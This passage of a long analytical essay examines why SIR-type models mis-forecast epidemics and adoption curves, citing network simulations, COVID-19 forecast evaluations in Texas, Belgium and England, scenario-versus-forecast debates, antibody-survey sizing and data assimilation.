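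The simulations moved the starting point by three or four steps and left everything else unchanged, including which links would transmit. By the time the spread could have crossed the whole four-dimensional network, only 13% of the people reached from at least one starting point had been reached from both. The figure was 40% in two dimensions.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because they include runs in which one of the two outbreaks died out early. They also concern who is reached, which matters to a health authority deciding where to send vaccines. A forecaster who needs only the total number of people reached can get it roughly right while being wrong about most of the individuals.

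### Travel, phone marketing and insurance

On the travel network, Chandrasekhar and colleagues treated the links with more than five trips as the true network and gave the forecaster only those with more than six. The forecast was up to 56% too low. When they added a similar number of links at random instead, it was up to 77% too low, because random links reach further into untouched areas.

The stricter threshold removes a sizable share of the links, roughly one in six. Since the chance of passing the disease on stays the same, R0 is about 3.0 on the fuller network instead of 2.5. The simulation also treats all links alike, so the disease spreads as easily between two tracts with six trips between them as between two with hundreds. This probably exaggerates the harm from leaving out the weakest links. With only 0.1 random links missing per tract, the largest underestimate was 31%, which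 is a fairer guide to the effect of small errors.

The choice of threshold also determines whether the spread looks local. If one trip is enough for a link, the average tract has 144 links and no two tracts are more than four steps apart, so a simulated epidemic reaches every tract almost immediately.

The Indian case uses villages in Karnataka where researchers had told a few people about a chance to win a mobile phone or a cash prize. Villagers who heard about it could make a free call to take part. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had network data for 69 villages, with an average of 196 households and about three starting households each. They set the probability of passing on the news at 0.13 per link, so that the number of simulated calls matched the actual number on average.

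Adding about 5% more links to the village networks raised the simulated total, making the original forecast 15% too low. Replacing one starting household with a neighbour produced a spread that overlapped the original by 61% partway through. The smaller error in the total makes sense, since a village soon runs out of households to reach. But with 6.5 links per household and a 0.13 chance of transmission along each, R0 is only about 0.85. The theorem requires an R0 above 1, so the villages illustrate the effect of missed links without really testing the theorem.

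The Chinese case is about estimating influence, not forecasting. Some rice farmers had attended intensive sessions about weather insurance, and the question was whether other farmers with better connections to them were more likely to buy it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated how often each household could expect to hear about the insurance through its network. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure was associated with a 2.9-percentage-point increase in purchases, from an average of 45.9%.

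They then deleted between 1.2% and 3.7% of the links at random, 2,500 times for each rate, and repeated the analysis. The estimates were about right on average, but individual ones varied widely. With 3.7% of links missing, errors of more than 20% were common, and the effect lost statistical significance in over 15% of the runs. The original result was only moderately strong (p = 0.02), so a small change could make it insignificant.

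Later work suggests that estimates of influence can remain reliable despite much larger errors in some networks. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) simulated several kinds of error, including one that moved 15% of the links, and concluded that consistent estimation is possible whenever the network's main structure can be recovered. But the simulated networks were very dense. At the same density, each of the 4,000 people in the artificial networks above would have about 500 links instead of six or ten.

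*Estimating Network Spillovers under Dense Measurement Error* (2026) proposed two estimators for networks in which every link is measured with some error. In simulations, both were more accurate than a GMM benchmark at estimating how an effect on one person spreads through the network. The simulations do not show that a forecaster can predict the middle of a sparse, local diffusion from an incomplete map of the network.

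### When local spread and missed links matter less

The theorem covers an intermediate period, after enough people have had a chance to use a missed link that the outcome no longer depends mostly on luck, but before the spread has reached nearly everyone it can. For a population the size of California's, with one time step per day, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that this period runs from about one month to eleven months if the total grows like t³, and from about one month to three months if it grows like t⁴.

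The theorem also requires the total to grow faster than t², so it does not quite cover the 10t² example or the two-dimensional network. In the simulations, the errors were largest in two dimensions, so the effect probably extends to these cases even though the proof does not.

The assumption of polynomial growth is more important. When growth is polynomial, an outbreak that starts late soon becomes almost as large as the original. In the 10t² example, an outbreak that starts five weeks late is 77% as large as the first one by week 40. When the total doubles every week, an outbreak that starts five weeks late stays 1/32 as large. A few missed links therefore add little when growth is exponential, and Chandrasekhar and colleagues find that they ruin the forecast only if they are common enough to form a large connected network of their own.

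They regard the exponential case as less interesting because the spread covers the population so quickly that forecasting hardly matters. That seems too dismissive, since a hospital would want to know how many patients to expect in those few weeks. The spread of a product or rumour through people with huge numbers of contacts may also be closer to this case than to local spread. Homogeneous mixing is then a better approximation, and missed links are a weaker explanation of a failed forecast.

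A forecaster can look for polynomial growth by multiplying the growth rate by the time since the start. The product stays roughly constant if growth is polynomial, at 2 in the 10t² example, and keeps rising if growth is exponential. But the check needs a reliable starting date and can't identify the cause. The growth rate would fall in the same way if people mixed homogeneously but gradually reduced their contacts, so that β declined during the fitting window.

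## The view that the process changes after the fitting window

A forecaster can estimate β, γ and N correctly from the first weeks of data and still get the following weeks wrong, because the values can change. For example, people may cancel plans when hospitals fill up, a company may cut its price, or people may get bored with a fad. A constant-rate SIR forecast assumes that the values stay the same after the fitting window, and earlier data cannot confirm that assumption.

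### What a later change does to the curve

When the rates change, the epidemic continues from where it is, but along a different SIR curve. Let s₁ and i₁ be the shares of the population that are susceptible and active at that moment, and let R₀′ be the new ratio of β to γ. Dividing the equations as before gives the active share i for any later susceptible share s:

$$i = i_1 + s_1 - s + \frac{1}{R_0'} \ln\frac{s}{s_1} .$$

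The peak comes when s falls to 1/R₀′, and the spread ends when i returns to zero.

Suppose a disease spreads in a population of 100,000 with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day. The fitting window closes when 5,000 people have been infected, about 2,400 of whom are still infectious. The forecaster's estimates are exactly right, so the first row of the table is the forecast. The other rows show what happens if the process changes the next day.

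| After the window closes | Active at the peak | Days until the peak | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (the forecast) | 15,300 | 17 | 79,700 |
| β falls by a quarter | 7,200 | 23 | 59,600 |
| β rises by a quarter | 22,800 | 14 | 89,100 |
| People stay active for a quarter less time | 7,200 | 17 | 59,600 |
| N doubles | 30,700 | 21 | 159,300 |

If β falls by a quarter, the forecast peak is more than twice the real one and the forecast total is a third too high. If β rises by a quarter, the forecast peak is a third too low, but the forecast total is only 11% too low because most people would have caught the disease anyway. Shortening the active period from 5 days to 3.75 (a rise in γ) gives the same peak and total as the fall in β, since the peak and total depend only on the ratio of β to γ, but the epidemic moves faster than it does when β falls.

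In the last row, another 100,000 susceptible people start mixing with the rest, as when a product goes on sale in a second city. The forecast levels off at half the true total. Reported cases can also exceed a forecast when testing expands.

A larger fall in β can also produce a second wave. If β halved, the epidemic would shrink at once and end after reaching about 21% of the population. The other 79% would still be susceptible, well above the 50% threshold for growth at the original rates. If people then went back to their old habits, any remaining case could restart the growth.

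### When people respond to the epidemic

The epidemic itself may cause the change in β. In *Economics and Epidemics* (2026), people weigh the benefits of going out to work, shop and trade against the risk of infection. When more people are infected, going out is riskier, so susceptible people have more reason to stay home, which lowers β.

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, measured what happens when a forecaster ignores this. They fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One had a constant β. In the other three, β fell as deaths rose, for example according to

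$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \, e^{-\zeta \, \delta I(t)} ,$$

where δI is the number of deaths per day and ζ measures how strongly people react to them. With ζ = 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission to 61% of its original level, and fifty reduce it to 8%. Transmission recovers as deaths decline, so the curve rises steeply and falls slowly, as it did in many states.

Each of the three behavioural models fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In every place, the constant model gave a lower R0 but implied a larger final reach. Its R0 was lower than that of the model with the strongest response by a median of 1.26, and its final reach was larger by a median of three percentage points.

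The constant model can have a lower R0 and still predict a larger epidemic because, with a constant β, growth stops only when the disease has infected enough susceptible people. In the behavioural models, growth can also stop because people are being careful. Pant and colleagues prove that for any given R0, a response of this kind never increases the final reach. When they fitted the constant model to deaths simulated from the behavioural models, the same two biases appeared, and grew as the simulated response became stronger.

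I would trust the direction of these biases more than their size.

Pant and colleagues allowed no R0 below 1.2, so by the final-reach equation the constant model had to predict that the first wave would infect at least 31% of every state's population, whatever the data. They also left out 31 places, mostly because deaths were too few or the first wave had no clear end. A good fit can't show that people were reacting to deaths. Governments closed schools and shops in the same weeks, and a model in which β falls as deaths rise would fit well whether transmission fell because of those closures or because people reacted to deaths.

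While deaths are still close to zero, β(t) is close to β₀ for any ζ, so early data contain almost no information about how strongly people will react. Adding behaviour to the model makes the forecast more realistic, but the forecaster has to get ζ from somewhere else, such as an earlier outbreak.

### Forecasts in Texas

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that the University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium made for the Austin area. These forecasts influenced local policy, including staged lockdowns. For 246 forecast dates between August 2020 and April 2022, the paper compares predicted hospitalisations, intensive-care patients and deaths with the actual numbers up to 20 days later.

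Sudhakar and colleagues split the forecast dates by whether the real numbers had been rising or falling on average over the previous 14 days. Their regressions imply these average errors, all of them too high:

| Days ahead | Hospitalisations, falling | Hospitalisations, rising | Intensive care, falling | Intensive care, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 21 | 39 | 11 | 22 |
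| 10 | 25 | 63 | 11 | 30 |
| 20 | 43 | 169 | 15 | 74 |

Forecasts of daily deaths were too high by about one to four on average. Sudhakar and colleagues call the pattern shocking, because a forecaster who knew that numbers were rising could have predicted the overestimate. The criticism is fair, but whether numbers were rising explains only 12% of the variation in the 20-day hospitalisation errors. The regressions also treat the errors as independent, which is doubtful because many of the forecasts cover overlapping weeks, so the reported standard errors are probably too small.

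The review mainly blames homogeneous mixing, the assumption of a closed population, and poor treatment of the delay between catching the disease and becoming infectious. It discusses behaviour and government restrictions under homogeneous mixing. Its example is Wuhan, where SIR models generally suggested that 25% to 70% of people would catch the disease, but less than 0.5% had done so by the time strict distancing had almost stopped new infections. This confuses uneven mixing with a change in the contact rate. If everyone halves their contacts, β halves, but people can still mix homogeneously.

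To track changes in behaviour, the Texas model estimated transmission partly from mobile-phone data on how much time people spent at home and how often they visited places such as bars, shops and schools. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that these data may have missed important changes in movement. But even perfect phone data would cover contacts only up to the day of the forecast, and the forecaster would still have to guess what people would do next.

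The errors are only partly consistent with a change in behaviour. During surges they grew rapidly with the forecast horizon, as one would expect if people became more careful as hospitals filled up. But the forecasts were already 20 to 29 hospitalisations too high one day ahead, and behaviour can hardly change hospital numbers that fast, so some of the bias must have another source. The review doesn't test any of its proposed causes by changing the model and forecasting again.

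Its conclusion that the findings apply to all compartmental models also goes too far for a study of one model in one metropolitan area. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, a 2021 comparison, found that many models were roughly unbiased or predicted too few deaths. Others, including Imperial College London's, substantially overestimated transmission even within four weeks. The comparison's explanation is that exponential growth rarely lasts, probably because people and governments react to it.

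### Forecasts and scenarios

Many modellers reply that critics are judging them on forecasts they never made. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, define a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually with no estimate of how likely they are. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, modellers who advise the British government reserve "projection" for an extrapolation in which the parameters stay constant, and "scenario" for one in which they change in some assumed way. By these definitions, a fitted SIR curve extended into the future is a projection, and it becomes a forecast only if someone also claims that the parameters will stay constant.

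In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, Kucharski compares a scenario to a poker player's calculation of the odds. If the player folds because the odds are bad, and so doesn't lose the money, nobody says the calculation was wrong. Kucharski contributed to about forty reports for the British government's modelling group during the pandemic and writes that hardly any contained a forecast. The only clear forecast Kucharski led was that the Delta variant would make up most sequenced British cases by mid-May 2021 if it was as transmissible as estimated and reopening went ahead as planned.

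*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes the same defence against the charge that early models caused panic by giving huge death estimates and hiding their assumptions. It argues that good models did state their assumptions, and that the largest figures described an epidemic with no intervention. A dire prediction can also change people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

In *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024) point out that many governments used projected hospital numbers in spring 2020 to persuade people to keep their distance. If people did so and infections fell, the projection had served its purpose, however far it was from the outcome. But a projection based on bad assumptions can miss by just as much, so the size of the error alone does not distinguish the two cases. Gerlee and colleagues suggest checking a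 scenario afterwards against the conditions that occurred, but they acknowledge that nobody may have measured those conditions, such as how much people reduced their contacts.

Occasionally the stated condition comes true. In December 2021, Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 COVID-19 deaths a day in England if the government did not significantly tighten restrictions. The government left them unchanged, and deaths peaked at 202 a day. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell argue that the scenario became a forecast once its condition was met, and that the forecast was bad. They had scaled up the Omicron wave in South Africa's Gauteng province to estimate a worst case equivalent to about 295 deaths a day in England.

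They are right that modellers can't dismiss such a miss by calling it a scenario. But the miss is weak evidence that transmission changed after the modellers had fitted their models. Streicher and colleagues note that the upper figure implied about 60 deaths for every 100 people admitted to hospital, when the actual number was about 10, so much of the error came from the assumptions about severity.

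An earlier British forecasting error fits the changing-process view better. In July 2021, as England prepared to lift its restrictions, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called 100,000 cases a day "almost inevitable", but the weekly average had just peaked at about 45,000. Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* recounts Ferguson's later explanation that the Euro 2020 football matches had temporarily increased contact between people, and that contact then dropped. If so, the data reflected transmission during the tournament reasonably well, and the mistake was to assume that the same pattern would continue into August.

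The Texas forecasts were short-term, so the distinction between forecasts and scenarios doesn't excuse their errors either. But it does suggest a better way to make longer-term forecasts. Runge and colleagues explain that a set of scenarios can form a proper forecast if it covers the important uncertainties and each scenario has a probability. Suppose the forecaster in the numerical case thought there was a 50% chance that β would stay the same, a 30% chance that it would fall by a quarter and a 20% chance that it would rise by a quarter. The average forecast total would be about 75,600, with a range from 59,600 to 89,100. Reporting that range is far more honest than reporting only the single figure of 79,700, but the probabilities come from the forecaster's judgement about people and governments and can't be derived from the fitted curve.

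### Ideas that lose and regain popularity

With ideas and fads, the rate at which people stop may change as much as the rate at which they start. Mazzarisi, Muscillo and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of ideas' popularity*, built a model in which people lose interest faster when an idea is everywhere. They begin with the SIRS model, an SIR model in which recovered people become susceptible again, here at rate ξ. They then replace the constant γ with a rate Γ that changes over time. With S, I and R as shares of the population,

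$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta SI + \xi R, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta SI - \Gamma I, \qquad \frac{d\Gamma}{dt} = \Gamma(\alpha I - \delta S) .$$

The α term makes Γ rise when many people are promoting the idea, because the idea then stops feeling new. The δ term (unrelated to the death rate above) makes Γ fall when many people are still open to the idea, because promoters stay keen while there are people left to persuade.

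As an idea catches on, A grows and Γ rises, until people drop the idea faster than others take it up. Those who dropped it gradually become open to it again. By then there are few promoters and a large audience, so Γ falls, the remaining promoters stick with the idea for longer, and it spreads again.

Whether this settles down depends on how strongly Γ reacts. When α and δ are equal, Mazzarisi and colleagues prove that the steady state becomes unstable and lasting cycles appear once α passes

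$$\alpha = \beta + \xi + \sqrt{\xi(\beta + \xi)} .$$

In the example, β is 0.5 and ξ is 0.4, which puts the threshold at 1.5. Below the threshold, popularity can settle with 40% of people promoting the idea. Above it, at 1.75 for instance, popularity rises and falls indefinitely without any outside event causing it.

The model's four parameters never change. The process seems to change only to a forecaster who assumes that γ is constant. If that forecaster fitted a model while the idea was catching on, the forecast would tend to overshoot, because people would later start to lose interest faster than they had in the fitting window. If the fitted model were also an ordinary SIR model, it would predict that the idea dies out and never comes back.

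Mazzarisi and colleagues tested the model on five years of weekly Google searches for the 1,000 most popular American queries. They removed trends and yearly patterns, then compared what was left with the model's cycles and with 500 random walks (series that move up or down by chance each week). For 97% of the queries, the remaining series was significantly closer to the model than to the average random walk. More informatively, for 58% it was closer to the model than to at least three-quarters of the random walks.

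This is modest evidence for the mechanism. They chose the best β for each query but didn't fit the random walks to anything. Removing the trend also forces a series to keep returning to its average, which a random walk need not do, so ordinary noise around a stable average would have been a harder benchmark to beat. They didn't try to forecast any of the series, and their measure of distance stretches and compresses time to line up the peaks, although a forecaster wants to know when the next peak will come.

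### The same curve without contagion

In all of these models, people still catch a disease or an idea from one another. *Accounting for Cultural Spread with an Economic SIR Model* (Gauthier, 2025) instead models people as deciding whether to acquire or give up a cultural trait at a market price. The number of people with the trait then follows a curve like an SIR model's, although nobody needs to meet or influence anyone else.

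A simpler hypothetical case shows how this can happen. A gadget costs $1,000 at launch, and the price falls by $10 a week. People buy it as soon as the price drops to what they think it is worth. Those valuations follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution around $500 with a scale of $50. After t weeks, the share of people who own the gadget is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2(t - 50)}} .$$

This is exactly the logistic curve of an SI model with β = 0.2 per week. A forecaster could fit that model to the sales with no error and conclude that owners were persuading their friends.

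Suppose the company stops cutting the price in week 45, at $550. About 27% of people own the gadget by then, and no one else buys it, but the contagion forecast rises to 88% by week 60. The forecaster would probably say that β had dropped to zero, even though owners never influenced anyone to buy. The same mistake could also lead the company to give away gadgets, which would speed up sales if owners influenced others but here would only replace purchases.

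Other mechanisms can also produce familiar adoption curves. *Innovation Adoption by Forward-Looking Social Learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) shows how S-shaped adoption can arise when consumers wait to learn whether a new product is good. In *Adoption epidemics and viral marketing* (McAdams and Song, 2025), an innovation spreads from person to person, but people judge its quality partly from when they hear about it. In this model, people can follow the crowd only early on, and adoption always stops eventually.

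A good fit therefore doesn't establish which mechanism produced the data, and the forecast depends on the mechanism. Contagion continues as long as adopters keep meeting susceptible people, falling prices attract adopters only while they keep falling, and caution lasts only while people are worried. To know which of these will continue, the forecaster needs evidence besides the curve, such as price records, surveys of why people adopted, or data on who had contact with whom.

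## The case that SIR models can forecast within limits

Defenders of SIR models can accept most of these criticisms and reply that forecasters expect too much from a short series. Forecasters can't determine the final total from a few weeks of counts, but they can forecast the next week or two, and further ahead if they use outside information or wait for the peak.

The earlier pair of products, with ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000 users, shows how forecast errors grow with the horizon. On day 10 nobody could tell them apart. A forecaster who picked the wrong ceiling would still be within 5% for day 20, but wrong by a factor of three for day 40. Errors in the growth rate also build up over time. If the true rate is 0.2 per day and the forecaster uses 0.21, the forecast is 7% too high after a week of exponential growth and 35% too high after 30 days.

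Forecasting only a short time ahead doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the Texas hospital forecasts were too high even one day ahead. It also doesn't help a forecaster who needs the final total, so much of the case for SIR forecasts depends on having outside information about γ and N.

### Measuring how long people stay active

Early growth reveals β − γ, but R0 is β/γ. If r is the early growth rate, then

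$$R_0 = 1 + \frac{r}{\gamma} ,$$

so a forecaster who can measure γ some other way gets R0 from the growth rate. In the first table of SIR epidemics, three outbreaks all grew at 0.2 per day and went on to reach 58%, 80% or 94% of the population. Suppose a study of individual patients shows that γ is 0.2 per day, give or take 10%. R0 is then between 1.9 and 2.1, and the final reach between 77% and 82%. A direct measurement would also separate the two fits to New York's Omicron wave, which had infectious periods of 2.9 and 25.6 days.

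In a retrospective study of forecasts for England's Omicron wave, Keeling and Dyson (2024) point out that estimating the time between one infection and the next generally requires data on individuals, often from households, which take longer to collect and are harder to analyse than case counts. Even with a measured γ, the forecaster still needs N to forecast the number of cases, because γ only helps to determine the share of N that the disease will reach.

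### How large an antibody survey has to be

An antibody survey tests a random sample of people for signs of past infection. Suppose it shows that a share q of the population has had the disease, and the authorities have recorded m cases so far. If they record a constant fraction of infections, those m cases are also a share q of the effective population, so

$$N = \frac{m}{q} .$$

If there are 500 recorded cases and a fraction q = 5% of people are infected, N is 500/0.05 = 10,000. The precision depends mainly on the number of positive tests in the sample. A survey of n people finds about nq positives, and the relative error in q is roughly 1/√(nq), so 100 positives give an error of about 10%.

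The table applies this to an epidemic with N = 10,000. The last column repeats the smallest errors possible in the earlier logistic example for an unbiased estimate that uses only the curve and a known β.

| Recorded cases so far | Share infected | People to survey for a 10% error in N | Smallest error from the curve alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 1,700% |
| 500 | 5% | 1,900 | 150% |
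| 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 16% |

Baek and colleagues prove more generally that after about N^b observed events, a survey whose size grows faster than N^(1−b) is enough to estimate N accurately. The exponent is 1−b because q is about N^b/N, so the number of positives, nq, keeps growing only if n grows faster than N^(1−b). The result gives a growth rate, not a recommended sample size. If N is a million and there have been 1,000 cases, N^(1−b) is also 1,000, but a survey of 1,000 people would find about one positive. A survey of 100,000 would find about a hundred. That is a big survey, but to estimate N from the curve alone, the forecaster would have to wait for at least 10,000 events or so.

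The calculation assumes a perfect test. Suppose 1% of people have been infected and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of the others. About half of the positives are then false, which halves the estimate of N. A forecaster who knows the false-positive rate can subtract it, but the error of a survey of 10,000 people is then about 14%, compared with 10% for a perfect test. If the false-positive rate is really 1.5% and the forecaster subtracts 1%, the estimate of N is a third too low. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and epidemiological parameters with uncertainty from serological surveys* provides a framework that allows for test errors and carries the remaining uncertainty into a forecast. It can also be used to calculate the sample size needed for a tolerable error.

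The survey can also improve decisions. Baek and colleagues consider an authority deciding whether to impose a costly measure that would stop all further infections. They prove that any rule based only on the observed epidemic has a regret (the extra cost compared with the best decision) of at least order N^(2/3). An authority that knew N could avoid much of this extra cost.

### Borrowing from places further along

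In spring 2020 there were few good antibody surveys, so Baek and colleagues took N from regions where the epidemic had already peaked. Their forecaster for American sub-state regions worked in three steps:

1. Fit an SIR model to the regions past their peak, and relate each region's N, as a share of its population, to some 60 demographic features such as age, health and poverty.
2. Use that relationship to set N in the other regions.
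3. With N set, estimate β for every region, allowing it to vary with demographic features and with phone data on how many people were staying at home.

They fixed γ at 1/4 per day, an average infectious period of four days.

The estimates of N may explain why this forecaster's early forecasts were much better than those from maximum likelihood. On 21 April, maximum likelihood tended to underestimate N in regions that had not yet peaked, which makes forecast cases level off too early. The borrowed values did not have this bias. Using a region's whole population as N was even worse. The weighted average error in cumulative cases was over 70% even on 21 May, when the model had already been fitted to the data it was supposed to match.

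Baek and colleagues also compared their state-level forecasts, up to 28 days ahead, with ten sets published by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose model was widely cited at the time. Baek and colleagues' forecasts had smaller percentage errors throughout, but this is weak evidence because their errors were for infections and the institute's were for deaths. They acknowledge that other models might have been harder to beat. The regional test also included only places where the epidemic had peaked by 21 May. It therefore left out regions where the epidemic was still growing, and where a low estimate of N would have caused the largest forecast errors.

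A large American state used the forecasts to decide where to send mobile hospital capacity. Baek and colleagues write that many of the predictions proved accurate and timely, but they give no figures. The approach depends on later regions resembling earlier ones. If testing expands in the meantime, a later region will record a larger share of its infections, and the borrowed N will be too low.

Product forecasters can similarly borrow from earlier products, as in the Bayesian Bass models. They can also collect a different kind of data on the product itself by asking customers how individual recommendations affect adoption. *Improving Penetration Forecasts Using Social Interactions Data* (Toubia, Goldenberg and Garcia, 2014) points out that most aggregate diffusion models don't capture this effect.

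### Online games in Britain and Australia

A forecaster can also borrow a whole fitted curve from another population. In *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, Kucharski (2016) studied four games from 2014 and 2015 in which people posted something online and nominated friends to do the same: downing a drink ("neknomination"), having icy water poured over them (the ice bucket challenge), taking a selfie without make-up, and sharing their first Facebook profile picture. Kucharski fitted an SIR model to daily British Google searches for each game, then compared the fitted model with searches in Australia.

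| Game | R0 | Days between one player and the next | Variation explained, Britain | Variation explained, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neknomination | 1.9 | 2.0 | 70% | 52% |
| No make-up selfie | 2.5 | 1.7 | 89% | 70% |
| Ice bucket challenge | 1.9 | 2.0 | 98% | 68% |
| First profile picture | 2.3 | 0.9 | 94% | 58% |

The Australian results are respectable for a model with no Australian parameters, but they are not precise. The model explained 52% to 70% of the variation, so its typical error was still 55% to 70% as large as the data's typical deviation from the mean.

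The model covered entire outbreaks, which peaked within about five to thirteen days in simulations, but Kucharski had data on the complete British outbreak. A forecaster in Australia would often not have had that. Neknomination peaked twice there, and the second peak coincided with the main British outbreak, so the first came too early for anyone to predict it from British data. The test also avoids the problem of N. Google reports search interest on a scale from 0 to 100, not as a number of searches, so a good match is little evidence that the model could predict how many people would play.

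The games offered unusually good outside information about γ, because their rules often gave players 24 hours. Kucharski used this as a prior, with a mean active period of one day, but the resulting estimates for neknomination and the ice bucket challenge were about two days. A separate study that traced nominations among well-known people also found about two days for the ice bucket challenge, so the longer period is probably right. With the same early growth, taking the 24-hour rule literally would halve the active period, lowering R0 from 1.93 to about 1.47 and the predicted final reach from 78% to 56%.

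For a rougher question, the rules were enough. In 2014 Kucharski had used them to predict that neknomination would last less than a month, and the later fit put its effective reproduction number below one within a week or two of the start. Before a game has spread at all, though, luck matters more than the model. Kucharski estimates that only 48% to 60% of first players would start a large outbreak. (The formula behind this range suits a model in which people stop at a constant rate. With the Poisson distribution that Kucharski specifies, the range would be 77% to 89%.)

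### Hospital forecasts before and after the peak

The best evidence for waiting comes from the simplified SIR model of COVID-19 hospital patients. Absil and colleagues fitted it to two weeks of Belgian data at a time, forecast the next 60 days, and moved the window forward. They divided the average forecast error by the average daily change in the number of patients, so a score of 1 means the forecast was off, on average, by one average day's change.

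The score was around 10 for most windows and 100 or more for some, but it fell to about 1 around the first peak. Three slightly different windows there gave average percentage errors of 27%, 7% and 8% over roughly the next two or three months. That is impressive for a model with four estimated numbers, although the 27% error shows how much the exact window matters.

Forecasts based only on data from before the peak were poor because such data can't separate the transmission parameter from the number of susceptible people. After the peak, the two are still hard to separate, but this matters much less because most of the change in patient numbers then comes from people leaving hospital. They leave at a rate γ, which is easy to estimate from discharges. In Belgium, γ was about 0.08 per day, which corresponds to an average stay of twelve or thirteen days.

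If the decline is so predictable, a forecaster may not need an SIR model for it. Absil and colleagues tested this by fitting a plain exponential curve to the same windows. For most windows, its errors were similar to the SIR model's. The SIR model was much more accurate only around the peak, because an exponential curve can't switch from growth to decline.

Choosing a window around the peak is easy in hindsight. To make the test fairer, Absil and colleagues wrote a rule that smooths the data, waits until a peak is clearly visible, and fits the model to about three weeks ending two weeks after that peak. The rule never uses later data. They then forecast the next 60 days for every Belgian province and French department:

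| Area | Best tenth score below | Median score | Worst tenth score above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian provinces | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| French departments | 3.0 | 8.5 | 18.8 |

The score was 0.7 for Belgium as a whole and 14 for France, so the same method, at the same stage of the epidemic, did twenty times worse in France. The French discharge data may be part of the reason, since the estimate of γ kept falling as the window moved. Absil and colleagues don't know what made the Belgian decline so easy to forecast.

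The successful forecasts reached two months ahead, but they started only after the peak and used daily admissions and discharges as well as the number of patients. They also depended on the decline continuing. The model has a single peak, so fitting it to any part of the first wave could not have predicted the second. Its accuracy also does not show that β stayed constant as restrictions changed. Absil and colleagues warn that fairly large jumps in β during the decline would have fitted the data just as well.

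### The Omicron wave in England

Hospital managers usually want to know the height of an epidemic's peak in advance. Keeling and Dyson tested whether it can be predicted, first with simulated epidemics and then with the Omicron BA.1 wave of December 2021 and January 2022.

They generated daily hospital admissions from a random SIR model and fitted an SIR model to longer and longer parts of each series. All the epidemics peaked on day 50. In a population of a million, fits to the first 40 days or fewer could reliably estimate only the growth rate. In a population of 100,000, forecasts of the peak became accurate only close to the peak. In a population of ten million, the forecasts improved sooner, but early ones were still much too high.

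The overestimates probably came from the priors. When Keeling and Dyson fixed the growth rate at its true value and drew everything else from the priors, the median peak was 233% of the true one. When the prior for the hospitalisation rate had the correct mean, the median was 48%. Before the peak, the forecast was so sensitive to these assumptions that improving one turned an overestimate into an underestimate, so outside information helps only if it is precise as well as roughly right.

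For the real wave, one thing was easy to estimate. A common laboratory test failed to detect one gene in Omicron BA.1, so it showed what share of cases the variant caused. If Omicron's growth rate is higher than that of the earlier Delta variant by a constant d, its share p follows a logistic curve:

$$\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)} \, e^{d t} .$$

In early December, d was about 0.4 per day in every English region. At that rate, a variant's share of cases grows from 5% to half in about a week. This forecast requires no value for N, γ or the severity of the disease. But around 13 December, d fell to about 0.2 in all seven regions at once, so a forecast based on the earlier rate would have overestimated how fast the variant's share grew after that date. Keeling and Dyson attribute the fall to a sudden change in behaviour.

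The height of the hospital peak was far harder to forecast. Keeling and Dyson refitted a detailed age-structured model every five days from 7 December to 16 January. One version assumed that Omicron differed from Delta only in spreading faster. With data up to mid-December, it predicted more than 20,000 admissions a day at the peak, and its prediction was still far too high in mid-January. The other version also estimated Omicron's infectious period, severity and ability to escape immunity. Its forecasts fell as data came in, but most captured the true peak only from 11 January, and all did only by 16 January. Admissions had clearly turned by then, so the forecasts gave almost no advance warning of the peak's height.

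The test was also easier than forecasting in real time, because it used complete records. At the time, the modellers had no new data between 18 December and 5 January because of the Christmas holidays.

The modellers had a lot of outside information: a model already fitted to Delta, estimates of how well vaccines worked, and early reports from South Africa. The reports on severity differed. At a scientific advisory meeting on 23 December, one estimate of the risk of hospital admission was 20% of Delta's, and another was 65% to 89%. Behaviour added even more uncertainty. Keeling and Dyson later estimated that changes in behaviour had roughly halved transmission during December. If Omicron was half as severe as Delta, the December projections ranged from a peak of 13,600 admissions a day under the weakest controls to about 1,850 in January under the strictest. Some scenarios matched what happened,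 but nobody could tell in advance which ones would.

Waiting for the peak didn't make the following weeks predictable either. The mid-January model forecast a steady decline through February, but cases stopped falling when a new variant, BA.2, spread. Nothing similar disrupted the Belgian forecasts for two months, but a forecaster in April 2020 couldn't have known that in advance.

### Updating the model as observations arrive

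Keeling and Dyson refitted their whole model each time. Data assimilation, a method that weather forecasters rely on, instead corrects a running model whenever a new observation arrives. The forecaster runs the model forward to the time of the next observation, compares the prediction with what was observed, and moves the model's values part of the way towards the observation. The more reliable the observation is relative to the prediction, the further the forecaster moves them.

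Suppose an SIR model predicts 1,200 active people on Sunday, with a standard deviation of 200. A new count comes in at 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The weight on the count is

$$K = \frac{200^2}{200^2 + 100^2} = 0.8 ,$$

so the updated number is 1,200 − 0.8 × 200 = 1,040, with a standard deviation of about 89. The next forecast starts from there.

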